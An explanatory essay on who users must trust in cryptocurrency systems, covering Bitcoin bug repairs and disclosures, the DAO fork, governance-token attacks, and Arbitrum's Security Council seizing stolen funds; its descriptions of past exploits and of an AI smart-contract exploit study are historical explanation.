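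These cases cannot show whether exchanges or self-custody lose more of people's money, because thefts from exchanges make headlines while most lost keys leave no trace. Which is safer also depends on the owner. A careful programmer with large savings has good reason to hold his own keys, but a person who loses her phone every year is probably safer with a solvent exchange, if she can tell which exchanges are solvent.

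Most of Binance's customers stayed. By 3 November, net withdrawals had reached $4.72 billion, about 3% of the assets on the platform. Some customers had already reduced their holdings there. Ryan Tan, who spoke to Reuters, had moved his savings to his own wallet after FTX collapsed and was in no hurry to withdraw the rest.

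## The developers who write and repair the software

Ben's node enforces whatever rules its software contains. Most Bitcoin nodes run Bitcoin Core, a free program that descends from Nakamoto's original. Its source code is public, so Ben could read it all before using it to check his payment for the piano. But the code is very long, and few bitcoin owners are programmers, so in practice he relies on the developers and on other people having read their work.

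### How a change reaches a user

A change to Bitcoin Core usually goes through these steps:

1. A programmer publishes the new code on GitHub, a website for sharing software. If it would change which blocks are valid, she normally also writes a Bitcoin Improvement Proposal (BIP), a public document that explains the change, and defends it on the developers' mailing list.
2. Other developers read and test the code and say whether they approve. They hold no formal vote, and the opinions of experienced reviewers count for more.
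3. A maintainer, one of about half a dozen people who can merge code into the project, judges whether the reviewers broadly agree and merges it.
4. The maintainers release a new version about twice a year.
5. Each user decides whether to install it, because Bitcoin Core does not update itself.

The maintainers cannot alter a node that is already running, and anyone can see the changes they merge. That visibility protects Ben only if competent people review the changes.

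Ben also downloads a finished program, which might not match its source code. Compiling the same source on two computers often gives slightly different files, so a mismatch wouldn't prove tampering. Bitcoin Core's developers therefore use reproducible builds, a way of compiling that gives everyone exactly the same file. Several people compile each release separately and sign its hash. Ben can compare his download with their hashes, or compile the program himself. Either check can reveal code added to the download, but not mistakes in the source.

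### 2010: 184 billion extra bitcoins

On 15 August 2010 the developer Jeff Garzik noticed a block with a transaction that spent 0.5 bitcoin and paid out about 184 billion, nearly 9,000 times the number that should ever exist. Bitcoin Institute's *Value overflow incident* (2010) explains how it passed the checks. The software stored amounts as whole numbers of hundred-millionths of a bitcoin and could hold at most about 92.2 billion bitcoin. A larger sum wrapped around to a negative number. The transaction had two outputs just below the limit, each positive as the rules required, but the software calculated their sum as about −0.01 bitcoin. Every node accepted the transaction because that sum was less than the 0.5 bitcoin being spent.

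The repair went as follows:

1. Nakamoto, posting as "satoshi", asked people to stop mining, because a shorter bad chain would be easier to overtake.
2. Within five hours of the discovery, according to Bitcoin Wiki's *Value overflow incident*, a new version was ready that rejected any transaction paying out more than 21 million bitcoin.
3. Nakamoto advised users to shut down, replace their copy of the blockchain with an older one from a forum member called knightmb, and install the new version.
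4. Two or three hours after the release, more than half of the nodes that Nakamoto was connected to had upgraded. The corrected chain overtook the bad one at block 74,691, which was 53 blocks after the faulty transaction.

The patch only made the rules stricter, a change known as a soft fork. Nodes running the old software also accepted the corrected chain as valid, so they switched to it once it contained more work.

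Bitcoin Institute concludes that users trusted Nakamoto's judgement and installed the patch without independent verification. This is slightly too strong, because the developer Gavin Andresen was also testing a patch of his own. But most users had only Nakamoto's word that the new version was sound, and he had written it in a hurry. The next day Nakamoto explained that he had chosen a manual fix because he could not write the automatic one "fast and carefully enough". Users had to rely on him like this for less than a day, after which anyone could take the time to study the patch.

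### 2013: going back to the old version

In February 2013, version 0.8 of the software replaced the database in which nodes kept their records. On 11 March a miner produced a block with more transaction inputs than any before it. Nodes with version 0.8 accepted the block, but many older nodes rejected it because their database could not lock enough records at once. *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* (Andresen, 2013) explained that this limit had become a rule about which blocks were valid, although nobody had written it as one. The rule was also inconsistent, since two nodes with the same old version could disagree about the same block.

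The blockchain split in two, with about 60% of the mining power on the 0.8 branch. Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork*, which annotates the developers' chat log, shows how they chose between the branches. Andresen first favoured the 0.8 branch because it had the majority. Old nodes were also warning their owners that they might need to upgrade. But another developer, Luke Dashjr, pointed out that old nodes would never accept the 0.8 branch, however much work it contained, whereas 0.8 nodes would switch to the old branch as soon as it was ahead. Reuniting the network therefore meant moving miners back to version 0.7.

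The operator of BTC Guild, a pool with between 20% and 30% of all mining power, happened to be in the chat and offered to downgrade. Moving a quarter of all mining power off the 0.8 branch would leave that branch with about 35%. The developers agreed, and BTC Guild and another pool, Slush, downgraded. A few developers who held a special key sent an alert to every node. They settled this in little more than an hour. The split lasted 24 blocks, or about six hours, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork*.

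During those hours, people running full nodes could not use them to determine which payments would last. A customer of the payment company OKPay spent the same coins, worth about $10,000, twice to show that it was possible. Merchants had to rely on the developers' diagnosis and on two pool operators, who gave up their rewards from the abandoned branch. The developers then released temporary rules to stop the old database from splitting the network again while people upgraded. In August 2013, a block that unpatched nodes could not process cut them off from the network.

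Vitalik Buterin, who later co-founded Ethereum, thought Bitcoin would have survived if the developers had done nothing, with some inconvenience to people on the old version. Princeton CITP replies that many miners leave their machines unattended, so the split could have lasted days and given thieves time to exploit it. Nobody can test either view, but even if Buterin was right, people on the old version would have had to upgrade on the developers' advice.

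### 2018: half an explanation

In 2018 the developers withheld the most serious part of the problem. A full node must check that a transaction does not list the same coin twice among its inputs. Bitcoin Core checked this in two places until version 0.14, when the developers removed one check to save time. The other check still caught the error, but it crashed the node instead of rejecting the block. Version 0.15 weakened the remaining check so that it often confirmed only that the coin existed. A miner could then have listed a 10-bitcoin coin from an earlier block twice and paid out 20. Ben's node would have accepted the block if it had been running that version.

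Bitcoin Core's *Full disclosure* (2018) gives the timeline, in universal time:

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 September, 14:57 | An anonymous person privately reports the crash to five developers |
| 17:47 | Matt Corallo discovers that the same bug could create coins |
| 20:48 | Slush's pool confirms that it has installed a patch, having heard only about the crash |
| 21:57 | The developers publish the patch and describe it as a fix for the crash |
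| 18 September, 20:44 | The repaired version is ready to download |
| 20 September, 19:50 | David Jaenson finds the more serious bug independently and reports it |

The developers published the full explanation on 20 September, after a post on a public forum had also revealed the danger. By then they believed that more than half of the mining power had upgraded. *On the initial notice of CVE-2018-17144* (Maxwell, 2018) says that the anonymous reporter withheld nothing, because the original report stated that the bug could not create coins.

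For three days, users had to trust a small group not to exploit the bug, sell it or let it leak. They also had to decide how urgently to upgrade without knowing the main reason to do so. The secrecy was probably justified, since an honest announcement would have told every miner how to create money. Maxwell had published a timestamped commitment to a test that demonstrated the bug, so the group could later prove when it knew. The ledger also let people check afterwards whether anyone had used the bug. Bitcoin Optech's *CVE-2018-17144* reports that nobody had used it on the main network, although somebody did on a test network after the disclosure.

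Developers now routinely keep flaws secret, and for longer than before. In November 2026 Bitcoin Core described three flaws that it had fixed in October 2025, as the Swiss news site CVJ.CH reports in *Bitcoin Core legt drei behobene Sicherheitslücken offen* (2026). The project waits to disclose such flaws until it no longer supports any vulnerable version. The worst of the three could stop miners from assembling valid blocks until they restarted their nodes, but it did not affect which blocks other nodes accepted.

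Waiting protects people who upgrade slowly only if nobody works out the flaw from the published fix. Jaenson did so within three days, and AI tools make it easier. Reiner (2026), in *Bitcoin Core Fast-Tracks Fixes, 44% of Nodes Unsupported*, reports that in October the project adopted a policy of speeding up fixes for flaws that AI could rediscover. That month, 43.6% of a sample of nodes were running versions that no longer received fixes.

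### Ethereum's several programs

Ethereum's developers try to limit the damage from a bug by having separate teams each write a program to the same specification. If one program has a mistake, the others should reject its faulty blocks. Each validator runs two programs, an execution client that processes transactions and a consensus client that handles votes on blocks.

Having several clients helps only if none is too widely used. A bug that disables a client with more than a third of the stake can stop blocks from becoming final, and a faulty client with more than two thirds could make an invalid block final. Validators running that client would then risk slashing if they returned to the correct chain.

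In December 2025 a bug in the consensus client Prysm reduced the share of validators voting to about 75%. Blocks still became final, but only narrowly. Estimates at the time were that slightly more than half of all validators ran Lighthouse, another consensus client, so the same bug there would have halted finality. Among execution clients, Geth's share was between 40% and 50%, down from roughly 80% at the start of 2024. These client shares are uncertain because blocks do not reliably record which program produced them.

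### Do developers owe their users anything?

The legal scholar Angela Walch argued in *In Code(rs) We Trust* (2019) that the leading developers of public blockchains act as fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or company director, has power over other people's property and must use that power in their interest. In Walch's view, users entrust developers with similar power. They depend on the developers' skill and good faith because they cannot judge the code themselves.

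The 2018 repair supports her description, since a few experts made an urgent decision for everybody and deliberately withheld the facts. Her conclusion that the law should hold developers to a fiduciary's duties is harder to accept. Many developers are volunteers or work on grants, and they might stop if users could sue them for a bug. It is also unclear who would owe the duty, since hundreds of people have contributed code and most have never made an important decision.

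Developers also reply that they only publish software, which users are free to refuse. Unlike a trustee, who can move a beneficiary's money without asking, a Bitcoin developer cannot move Ben's.

An English case came close to testing these arguments. Tulip Trading, a company associated with the computer scientist Craig Wright, claimed that hackers had deleted its keys to about 111,000 bitcoin. In 2021 it sued a group of developers, arguing that they had a fiduciary duty to write a patch restoring its control of the coins. The developers answered that they were a changing group with no power to impose such a patch. The High Court rejected the claim in 2022 as having no real prospect of success. In February 2023 the Court of Appeal disagreed and allowed the case to go to trial, because it was arguable that the developers controlled the software and that owners had entrusted their property to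 them.

The trial never took place. In March 2024 another English judge found that Wright had falsely claimed to be Nakamoto and had forged documents to support the claim. Tulip Trading dropped its case soon afterwards. The Court of Appeal had decided only that the question deserved a trial, so the question remains unsettled in English law.

### Testing the right to refuse

A dispute that began in 2025 shows how much the freedom to refuse matters. People can store pictures and other data in Bitcoin transactions, for example in a field called OP_RETURN. By default, nodes running Bitcoin Core did not pass on transactions with more than 83 bytes in this field. Version 30, released in October 2025, effectively removed that limit.

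According to The Block's *Bitcoin's BIP-110 supporters split onto minority chain as main network pulls ahead* (2026), supporters of the change argued that miners were already accepting larger amounts of data for high fees, and that people who could not use OP_RETURN would find other methods that burdened the network more. Opponents objected that the data crowded out payments, had to stay on every full node forever, and might include illegal material.

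Opponents could decline to install version 30 or switch to Bitcoin Knots, a rival version maintained by Dashjr, who had argued for the downgrade in 2013. Either was easy but had little effect on what entered the blockchain, because the 83-byte limit governed only which transactions a node passed on. Once a miner had put a transaction that exceeded the limit in a block, every node still had to accept it as valid.

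Some opponents therefore tried to change the rules themselves. BIP-110 would have restricted embedded data for about a year. It needed support from 55% of blocks in a two-week period to take effect without a split, but reached 2.53% (51 of 2,016). The Defiant's *BIP-110 Bitcoin Fork Stalls at Two Blocks as Its Only Miner Quits* reports that all 51 came from one pool, Ocean, where Dashjr was chief technology officer. The developer Peter Todd had already embedded the proposal's whole text in a transaction that obeyed the restrictions, showing that they would be easy to evade.

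On 8 August 2026, nodes that enforced BIP-110 began to reject every block that did not signal support, which cut them off from the main chain. Their own chain gained two blocks and stalled. Two days later, by one count, about 12% of reachable nodes (3,125 of 27,046) were stuck at that chain's last block and saw no new payments. Ocean had also directed some miners to the breakaway chain for about 18 hours without their knowledge, and it promised to repay them about 0.3 bitcoin.

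On the developers' mailing list, Murch (2026) argued that the network had rejected the proposal and that the smaller chain was now a separate coin. Greg Tonoski objected that he was still running a node on that chain and accepting payments. Both descriptions were accurate. Tonoski could refuse the main chain, but almost nobody else still used the smaller one, so few people could pay him on it.

The breakaway chain inherited Bitcoin's mining difficulty. In *Draft BIP*, Dashjr estimated that with so few miners the next adjustment would take about 25 years. Rather than wait, the chain's supporters changed the mining method so that existing Bitcoin hardware no longer worked, and the new chain was running by 31 August, according to CryptoPotato's *Ripple CTO Emeritus*. They also introduced a new block header format and a temporary limit on block size. Dashjr calls this chain Bitcoin and the larger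 one "Spamcoin". Users who left because they distrusted Bitcoin Core's developers now depend on a much smaller group, which rewrote basic parts of the system in about three weeks.

Refusing an update is much more effective at preventing a change in the rules. If Bitcoin Core's maintainers released a version that created more than 21 million coins, every node running an older version would reject the extra coins without its owner doing anything. The Block's *eCash Drivechains* notes that Bitcoin has had no soft fork since 2021 and that any organised group of economic actors has an effective veto over upgrades. This gives users a check on developers that bank customers do not have. It does not help with an urgent repair, when refusing may leave a user exposed to the bug, or with a default setting that the user cannot change on other people's nodes.

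### Audits and old contracts

Anyone can publish a smart contract without the long review that Bitcoin Core's code receives, so projects often pay a security firm for an audit. The auditors examine a particular version of the code, usually for a few weeks, and list the flaws they find. A user can check that the contract on the blockchain matches the version they examined, but she has to trust their skill and their independence from the project that pays them. An audit normally doesn't cover later changes to the code, the security of the keys, or settings such as KelpDAO's single verifier.

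A flaw in a contract can go unexploited for years, even though thieves have every reason to look for it. In January 2026, a thief took about $26 million from a contract that Truebit, a project for verifying computations, had put on Ethereum almost five years earlier. The contract sold tokens at a price set by a formula. The thief asked for so many tokens that a sum in the formula became too large to store and wrapped around to a small number, which reduced the price to almost nothing. The thief then sold the tokens back to the contract for ether. Bitcoin's software had the same kind of mistake in 2010. Newer versions of Ethereum's main programming language prevent it by default, but they do not change contracts that are already on the blockchain.

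Searching old contracts for such mistakes used to require an expert. For *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic had ten AI models attack copies of 405 contracts on simulated blockchains. People had attacked the original contracts between 2020 and 2025. The models produced working exploits for 207 of them. Some models might have learned about the original attacks in training, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts attacked after March 2025. The models exploited 19 of these, in attacks that would have yielded $4.6 million.

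The researchers also tested 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, so an attacker would barely have broken even. But the run cost only about $1.22 per contract, far less than a human expert would charge, and newer models are likely to find more flaws.

Developers can use the same agents to check their code before they publish it. Once a contract is in use, finding a flaw before thieves do may not be enough to protect users. If nobody can change the code, the developers can only warn users to withdraw their money, and the warning may also alert thieves. A contract that someone can change can be repaired, but its users must trust whoever has that power.

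## Who can override the code

Some of Ethereum's early supporters thought nobody should have the power to change a running contract. Their slogan was "code is law". The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had popularized the phrase in 1999 to warn that software limits what people can do much as laws do, and so deserves the same scrutiny. Blockchain users instead took it to mean that whatever a smart contract does is final, even if the result surprises the people who wrote it. An investment fund called The DAO tested this idea within a year of Ethereum's launch.

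### The DAO

The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was a fund with no managers. Investors sent ether to its smart contract, received tokens, and were to vote on which projects to finance. It opened on 30 April 2016 and within a month held about 11.5 million ETH, which was worth more than $150 million and made up nearly 14% of all ether.

A member who disagreed with the others could withdraw her share into a new fund. The contract paid her first and reduced her balance afterwards. On Ethereum, a payment to another contract can set off that contract's code, so the recipient could ask for a second withdrawal before The DAO had finished recording the first. In simplified form, the attack worked like this:

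1. The attacker, whose balance is 10 ETH, sets up a contract to receive his money and requests a withdrawal.
2. The DAO checks his balance, finds 10 ETH, and pays him 10 ETH.
3. The payment sets off the attacker's contract, which requests another withdrawal. His recorded balance is still 10 ETH, so The DAO pays again.
4. After 30 rounds his contract stops asking. The DAO then sets his balance to zero, having paid him 300 ETH.

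Reducing the balance before paying would have prevented this. Peter Vessenes, a blockchain entrepreneur, described the general flaw publicly on 9 June. By 14 June programmers had proposed fixes for The DAO, but its members had to approve them. On 17 June an attacker used the flaw to take 3.6 million ETH, worth about $50 million. The DAO's own rules prevented the attacker from moving the ether out of the new fund for 28 days, which gave others time to debate a response.

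Some people wanted to leave the ledger alone. Others proposed a soft fork, under which miners would refuse any transaction that moved the stolen ether. Researchers found a weakness in this plan just before it was due to start. A miner would have to run a transaction to discover that it touched the stolen ether, then discard it without collecting a fee, so an attacker could flood the network with such transactions without paying for them. Meanwhile Griff Green, The DAO's community manager, organised volunteers who used the attacker's method to rescue ether that other thieves could still have taken.

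The remaining proposal was a hard fork, a change that nodes running the old software would reject. It would move The DAO's ether, including the stolen part, without any holder's signature, to a contract from which investors could collect refunds. Ether holders could signal their opinion in a vote held at short notice on 15 and 16 July, but the holders who took part had only 5.5% of all ether. Of that share, 87% was in favour, and a quarter of the support came from a single address.

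The vote was not binding, but most miners and users installed the new software, and the fork took effect on 20 July at block 1,920,000. A minority kept the old software and the old history, and their chain became Ethereum Classic, where the theft was never reversed. Full nodes on each side accepted their own chain as valid, and no check could establish which one was the real Ethereum. The Ethereum Foundation, which owned the trademark, gave the name to the altered chain.

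### Theft or a permitted withdrawal?

Whether the attacker stole anything depends on what the investors had agreed to. Under The DAO's written terms, the code on the blockchain was the whole agreement and took precedence over any description of it. Anyone could read that code before investing, and Ethereum ran it correctly. In 2010, Bitcoin's developers had restored the network's own limit on new coins after a bug broke it. But none of Ethereum's rules had failed in 2016, so the fork made an exception to them for one application. Opponents also feared that if users could reverse one transfer by popular demand, later victims and governments could ask them to reverse others.

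Supporters of the fork answered that the code was a faulty attempt to write down an agreement. Investors expected each member to withdraw her own share once, and hardly anyone would have paid in knowing that one member could withdraw everybody's. On this view, the fork corrected the program in the way courts sometimes correct a written contract that plainly fails to record what both sides intended.

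If "code is law" means that everything the system permits is legitimate, then the fork was as legitimate as the withdrawal, because Ethereum's software has never prevented people from installing a different version and following a different chain. An opponent of the fork can reply that it broke an understanding among users that nobody would rewrite balances. But this appeals to something outside the code, and The DAO's investors can also do that to object to the withdrawal.

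Supporters have more trouble explaining who decides what users had agreed to, and which victims get help. The DAO held so much ether that an unusual number of people stood to gain from a reversal. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed shared code that many wallets made by the company Parity depended on, and about 514,000 ETH became impossible to move. Nobody had intended that either, and Parity's developers proposed a change to Ethereum that would restore the code. But ether holders voted against it in April 2018, and the network never adopted it.

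### Buying, borrowing and holding votes

Many later projects gave decisions about their code to the holders of a governance token, a tradable token that usually carries one vote. This gives the most influence to the people with the most money in the project. It also lets outsiders buy or borrow votes and custodians vote with their customers' tokens.

That last possibility decided a fight over Steem, a blockchain for social media, in 2020. Steem's token holders elect 20 leading "witnesses", who produce most of the blocks. That February Justin Sun, the founder of another blockchain, bought Steemit, the company that ran Steem's main website and held roughly a fifth of the tokens. The witnesses feared that he would use these tokens to vote, so they changed the software to freeze them. On 2 March the exchanges Binance, Huobi and Poloniex staked tokens that their customers had deposited and used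 them to vote for Sun's candidates.

Each token could support up to 30 candidates at full weight, so the largest group voting together could win every seat. Sun's candidates replaced all 20 leading witnesses and lifted the freeze. Binance and Huobi later withdrew their votes and said they had believed they were supporting a routine upgrade. Staking locked the tokens for up to 13 weeks, although customers had been told they could withdraw at any time.

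Sun's opponents copied the ledger to a new chain, Hive, but left out Steemit's tokens. In May the witnesses on Steem seized tokens worth about $5 million from 64 accounts, many belonging to Hive supporters. By then both sides had used their control of the software to take away tokens they thought their opponents should not have.

Beanstalk, a stablecoin project on Ethereum, lost its contracts to borrowed votes in April 2022. Its rules let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal immediately, provided that the proposal was at least a day old. The attacker proceeded as follows:

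1. He submitted a proposal that would send Beanstalk's assets to him, and another that would donate $250,000 to Ukraine.
2. A day later he took flash loans of about $1 billion and deposited the money in Beanstalk, which gave him more than two thirds of the votes.
3. He voted for his own proposal, carried it out, and repaid the loans from what he received.

The attacker carried out every step after the first in a single transaction. Beanstalk's users lost about $182 million, and the attacker kept about $76 million. The one-day delay was supposed to give people time to study proposals, but nobody stopped this one. When Beanstalk restarted that August, a multisig, rather than a token vote, controlled its upgrades.

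Projects can guard against such loans by counting only tokens that voters already held in an earlier block, but not all of them do. Attackers also used a flash loan of 4.6 million governance tokens to take over the bridge of Shibarium, a blockchain linked to the Shiba Inu token, according to Digital Money Box's *Shibarium Reboots After $4M Hack, Pledges User Refunds*.

Counting earlier balances does not stop someone from buying enough votes. As with UMA's votes on disputed bets, nothing ensures that a majority costs more than an attacker could gain from it. The gain can far exceed the cost when a project is winding down, because its token becomes cheap and its voters lose interest while old deposits remain.

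Neutron, a blockchain in the Cosmos group of networks, had been in maintenance mode since June 2026. White reports in *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* that somebody bought enough of its governance tokens that September to win a vote, for $20,200. The vote gave the buyer control of two applications whose contracts held $9.5 million, about 470 times what the tokens cost.

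He moved $1.8 million to Ethereum before people intervened. Neutron stopped first. The validators of the Cosmos Hub, the largest network in the group, then halted that chain for about 24 hours, blocking all its users' payments. Neutron had been independent of the Hub since voters there approved the change in *[PROPOSAL 993][PASSED] Neutron and the Hub* (2025). The attacker had won the vote under Neutron's rules, but while the Hub was stopped, its validators agreed to take most of his gains. They agreed to move about 1.73 million ATOM, the Hub's coin, from his wallet to a multisig controlled by several companies that run validators.

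### Upgrade keys

Ethereum contracts normally cannot change, so developers who want to repair them later split each one in two. Users deal with a proxy, a contract that holds the assets and passes each request to a second contract containing the working code. The proxy stores the second contract's address, and anyone who can change that address can replace the code, a power called an upgrade key. Thieves emptied Bybit's wallet by tricking the signers into making this kind of change.

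Ana can read a contract's code today and confirm that it pays out only to depositors, but whoever holds the upgrade key could replace that code tomorrow. The public has a similar problem with an AI company that can rewrite its own safety policy. Many projects therefore add a timelock, a delay between announcing a change and putting it into effect, so that Ana can withdraw her money if she dislikes the new code. The delay doesn't work for emergency repairs, because a thief could read the announcement and exploit the flaw before the fix takes effect.

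Networks such as Arbitrum One have to balance these dangers on a large scale. Arbitrum One is a "layer 2" network, which processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and reports the results back to it. Contracts on Ethereum hold the assets users have moved to Arbitrum One, and a proof system is supposed to stop false reports from releasing those assets. But if a council can replace these contracts at will, the proof system protects users only as long as the council leaves it in place.

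L2BEAT, an organisation that tracks layer 2 networks, has graded this dependence in stages since 2023. It has revised the details, but the main requirements are:

| Stage | Checking the network's results | Overriding the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Outsiders can reconstruct the ledger from data on Ethereum, but the proof system may be missing or incomplete | Whoever holds the upgrade key may be able to act at once |
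| 1 | A proof system works, and users can withdraw without the operator's help | A council of at least eight, including outsiders, can act at once if three quarters agree; other changes must leave users at least seven days to withdraw |
| 2 | Anyone can take part in the proof system | The council can act only on errors that the contracts themselves detect; other changes must leave users at least 30 days |

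In 2025 L2BEAT rated Arbitrum One at stage 1. Holders of its governance token, ARB, elect the 12 members of its Security Council, and any nine of them (exactly three quarters) can replace the network's core contracts immediately. Under the formula for bridge committees, if each member had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of an attacker controlling at least nine would be about one in 2.7 billion.

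The council has mostly used its power to repair software. In October 2025, it fixed a flaw about two hours after the Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, reported it, according to the council's post *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025). In May 2026, it repaired a contract that carries out token holders' decisions, according to another council post, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026). Between these two repairs, it also used its power for a purpose other than repairing software.

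### April 2026: moving a thief's ether

After the theft from KelpDAO's bridge on 18 April 2026, 30,766 ETH linked to the thief, worth about $71 million, sat at an address on Arbitrum One. Only the thief had the key. The council took the ether without it, as *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) explains:

1. It replaced the code of the Inbox, the contract on Ethereum through which messages enter Arbitrum One. The new version let the council send a message in the name of any address.
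2. It sent a message in the name of the thief's address that transferred the ether to a new address, from which only a decision by Arbitrum's governance could release it.
3. It restored the Inbox's original code.

All three steps happened in one Ethereum transaction. Arbitrum's nodes accepted the transfer because their rules require them to execute messages from the Inbox. The action must have happened on the evening of 20 April, about two days after the theft. The council dates it to 11:26 p.m. New York time on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. that day.

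Nine of the 12 members voted for the transfer. The contract requires nine votes, so the count does not show that anyone objected, although Bitcoinist's *Arbitrum Acts Fast* (2026) takes it as a sign of division. Council member Griff Green, who had organised the rescue at The DAO ten years earlier, described "countless hours of debates, technical, practical, ethical and political". Arbitrum said law enforcement had provided information on the thief's identity.

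Most replies on Arbitrum's forum thanked the council, though several of the people thanking it were uneasy about how it had acted. One of them, Robby Greenfield, pointed out that the method was not limited to stolen funds. Nine people had shown that they could act in the name of any address on the network. Others asked who may request such an action and what would justify it, since the council had published no criteria.

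### Whose ether was it?

Releasing the ether required a vote. On 25 April, KelpDAO, the developers of the lending platform Aave, and others proposed using it to restore the backing of KelpDAO's token. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Backs $71M Kelp ETH Release* reports that about 91% of the votes in a preliminary poll were in favour and nearly all the rest were abstentions.

On 1 May, lawyers for people with American court judgments against North Korea served a restraining notice on "Arbitrum DAO", the body of token holders. The lawyers argued that North Korea had an interest in the ether because investigators had attributed the theft to it. Gerstein, in *[Constitutional] AIP*, posted the notice on the forum. The notice forbade any transfer, on pain of contempt of court. The judgments it lists total about $877 million before interest. Bankless warned in *arbitrum dao approves 70m eth release despite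 court imposed restraining order* that members who defied the notice might face unlimited personal liability.

Another participant in the *[Constitutional] AIP* thread replied that a thief acquires no title to what he steals, so the ether still belonged to the victims. That is a strong argument about the stolen tokens, but it applies less directly to the ether. The thief obtained the ether by borrowing against those tokens, and the law can treat property obtained by deceit differently from property taken outright.

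On 8 May the court allowed a compromise. According to Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), token holders could vote to send the ether to Aave LLC, an American company, without breaching the notice. The restraint would then apply to Aave LLC, which had to keep the ether until the court decided what could be done with it. During the vote, one participant in *[Constitutional] AIP* compared the amount in the transaction with the amount in the proposal and found a small, unexplained difference. Such checks let voters see what they were approving, but not who owned the ether.

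The seizure had made the legal claim possible. While only the thief could move the ether, a court order would have had no effect on it. Once the council had moved it into the custody of people subject to American law, the victims and anyone else with a claim against North Korea had a chance to recover it.

### October 2026: the method used again

The council used the same method after the theft from Binance. At 00:08 UTC on 30 October, within hours of the attack, it moved 8,426 ETH and 74.56 million ARB from an address linked to the thieves. These were worth about $31 million at prices a few days later, or half a percent of what Binance had lost.

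Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-written summary of a technical post and the council's statement, explains that the transfers bypassed the holder and had no signature. They also used up the address's next transaction numbers, which invalidated anything the thieves had signed in advance for those numbers. Anyone who looked up the Inbox's code afterward would find the original version, but the temporary change remains visible in Ethereum's event log.

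On 5 November Binance asked the token holders to release the assets. Its proposal relies on another temporary change to the Inbox, this time subject to a vote. The quorum is half the ARB that holders have delegated for voting, with a minimum of 150 million and a maximum of 450 million, according to 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. The thieves had taken voting tokens equal to about half the minimum quorum. By 2 December, 160.6 million ARB had voted in favour against a threshold of 150 million, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026). Voting was due to close two days later.

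Even if the proposal is approved, a court could still keep the assets from Binance. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports that a court in Abu Dhabi named the Arbitrum Foundation in an injunction of 18 November as one of the parties holding frozen assets. The proposal forbids delivery while a court order prevents it, and Binance must give up the assets if a court finds that they belong to somebody else. Binance also promised to cover the legal costs and liabilities of the council's members, the Foundation and Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum. The promise has no upper limit but excludes fraud and wilful misconduct.

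### Two days for the council, seven weeks for the voters

A change to Arbitrum's core contracts that does not go through the council takes much longer. The KelpDAO proposal, as Goverland (2026) reproduces it, gives these stages:

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Discussion on the forum | 7 |
| Preliminary poll | 7 |
| Wait before voting | 3 |
| Binding vote | 14 to 16 |
| Waiting period on Arbitrum | 8 |
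| Message from Arbitrum to Ethereum | at least 7 |
| Waiting period on Ethereum | 3 |

The whole process takes about 49 days, at least 35 of them after the proposal is formally submitted. Older accounts give a minimum of 37 days including the poll, because the waiting period on Arbitrum used to be three days instead of eight. The longer wait gives users who object to a change time to move their assets back to Ethereum before it takes effect.

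Costs to users caught up in the KelpDAO theft grew daily during this deliberation, and one delegate in *[Constitutional] AIP* suggested skipping the preliminary poll and spending part of the saved week on discussion. A thief could have moved the ether hundreds of times during a seven-week process, so requiring a vote before any seizure would in practice have prevented seizures. Under Arbitrum's arrangement, the council decides whether to seize funds urgently, and voters decide where the money goes.

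Companies that issue tokens can override the code without a vote. On 1 December, the administrator of the stablecoin USD1 moved $27.82 million of it out of a wallet linked to the Binance theft without the holder's cooperation, according to Coin Insider's *$27.82M in Frozen USD1 Linked to Binance Hack Moves*. The tokens went to an address labelled as Binance's, then five minutes later to another wallet whose owner is unconfirmed.

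### The case for discretion and the case against it

The best argument for emergency powers is that programmers cannot foresee everything. The DAO's fix was ready or nearly ready while it still needed members' approval, and a council might have installed it in time. Arbitrum's council recovered about $100 million of stolen assets in two operations, with no reported harm to other users. A council can also protect token voting from the kind of attack Neutron suffered. At early November prices, the minimum quorum of 150 million ARB was worth about $23 million, while Arbitrum's contracts hold assets worth billions of dollars. Buying that many tokens would drive up the price, and other holders could vote no, but if an attacker won, the council could still intervene during the waiting periods.

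*Legitimate Overrides*, a research project published on an Ethereum forum, tries to measure the benefit of overriding the code. It lists 705 thefts and other exploits between 2016 and 2026, with losses of $78.81 billion, and 137 interventions that it credits with preventing $2.51 billion in losses. The figure for prevented losses is less certain because it depends on an estimate of what would have happened without the interventions. It also leaves out the disadvantage to users of relying on a council that might one day act against them.

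The more familiar danger is that an attacker captures the council. The one-in-2.7-billion figure depends on the members failing independently, but they all approve the same transaction. In April, Arbitrum contributors prepared the transaction, and the council's members checked it before signing. If an attacker corrupted the preparation and the members relied on the same tools to check it, nine signatures might add as little protection as Bybit's three did. An attacker could also deceive the members in person, a method Drift's thieves reportedly used to steal far less than control of Arbitrum would be worth.

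People who can override the code can be forced to do so without being deceived. In February 2023 the High Court in London ordered Oasis, a company that ran a website for managing crypto loans, to help recover ether stolen from the Wormhole bridge a year earlier. Oasis could comply because the thief had been using contracts that it could upgrade. Few people would object to that result, but a government could demand the same treatment of a dissident's savings, and council members with known names and addresses would have to obey, resign or risk prison. Binance's unlimited promise to cover council members' costs suggests that acting even for a victim carries a legal risk. The next council might be more cautious if the victim could not afford such a promise.

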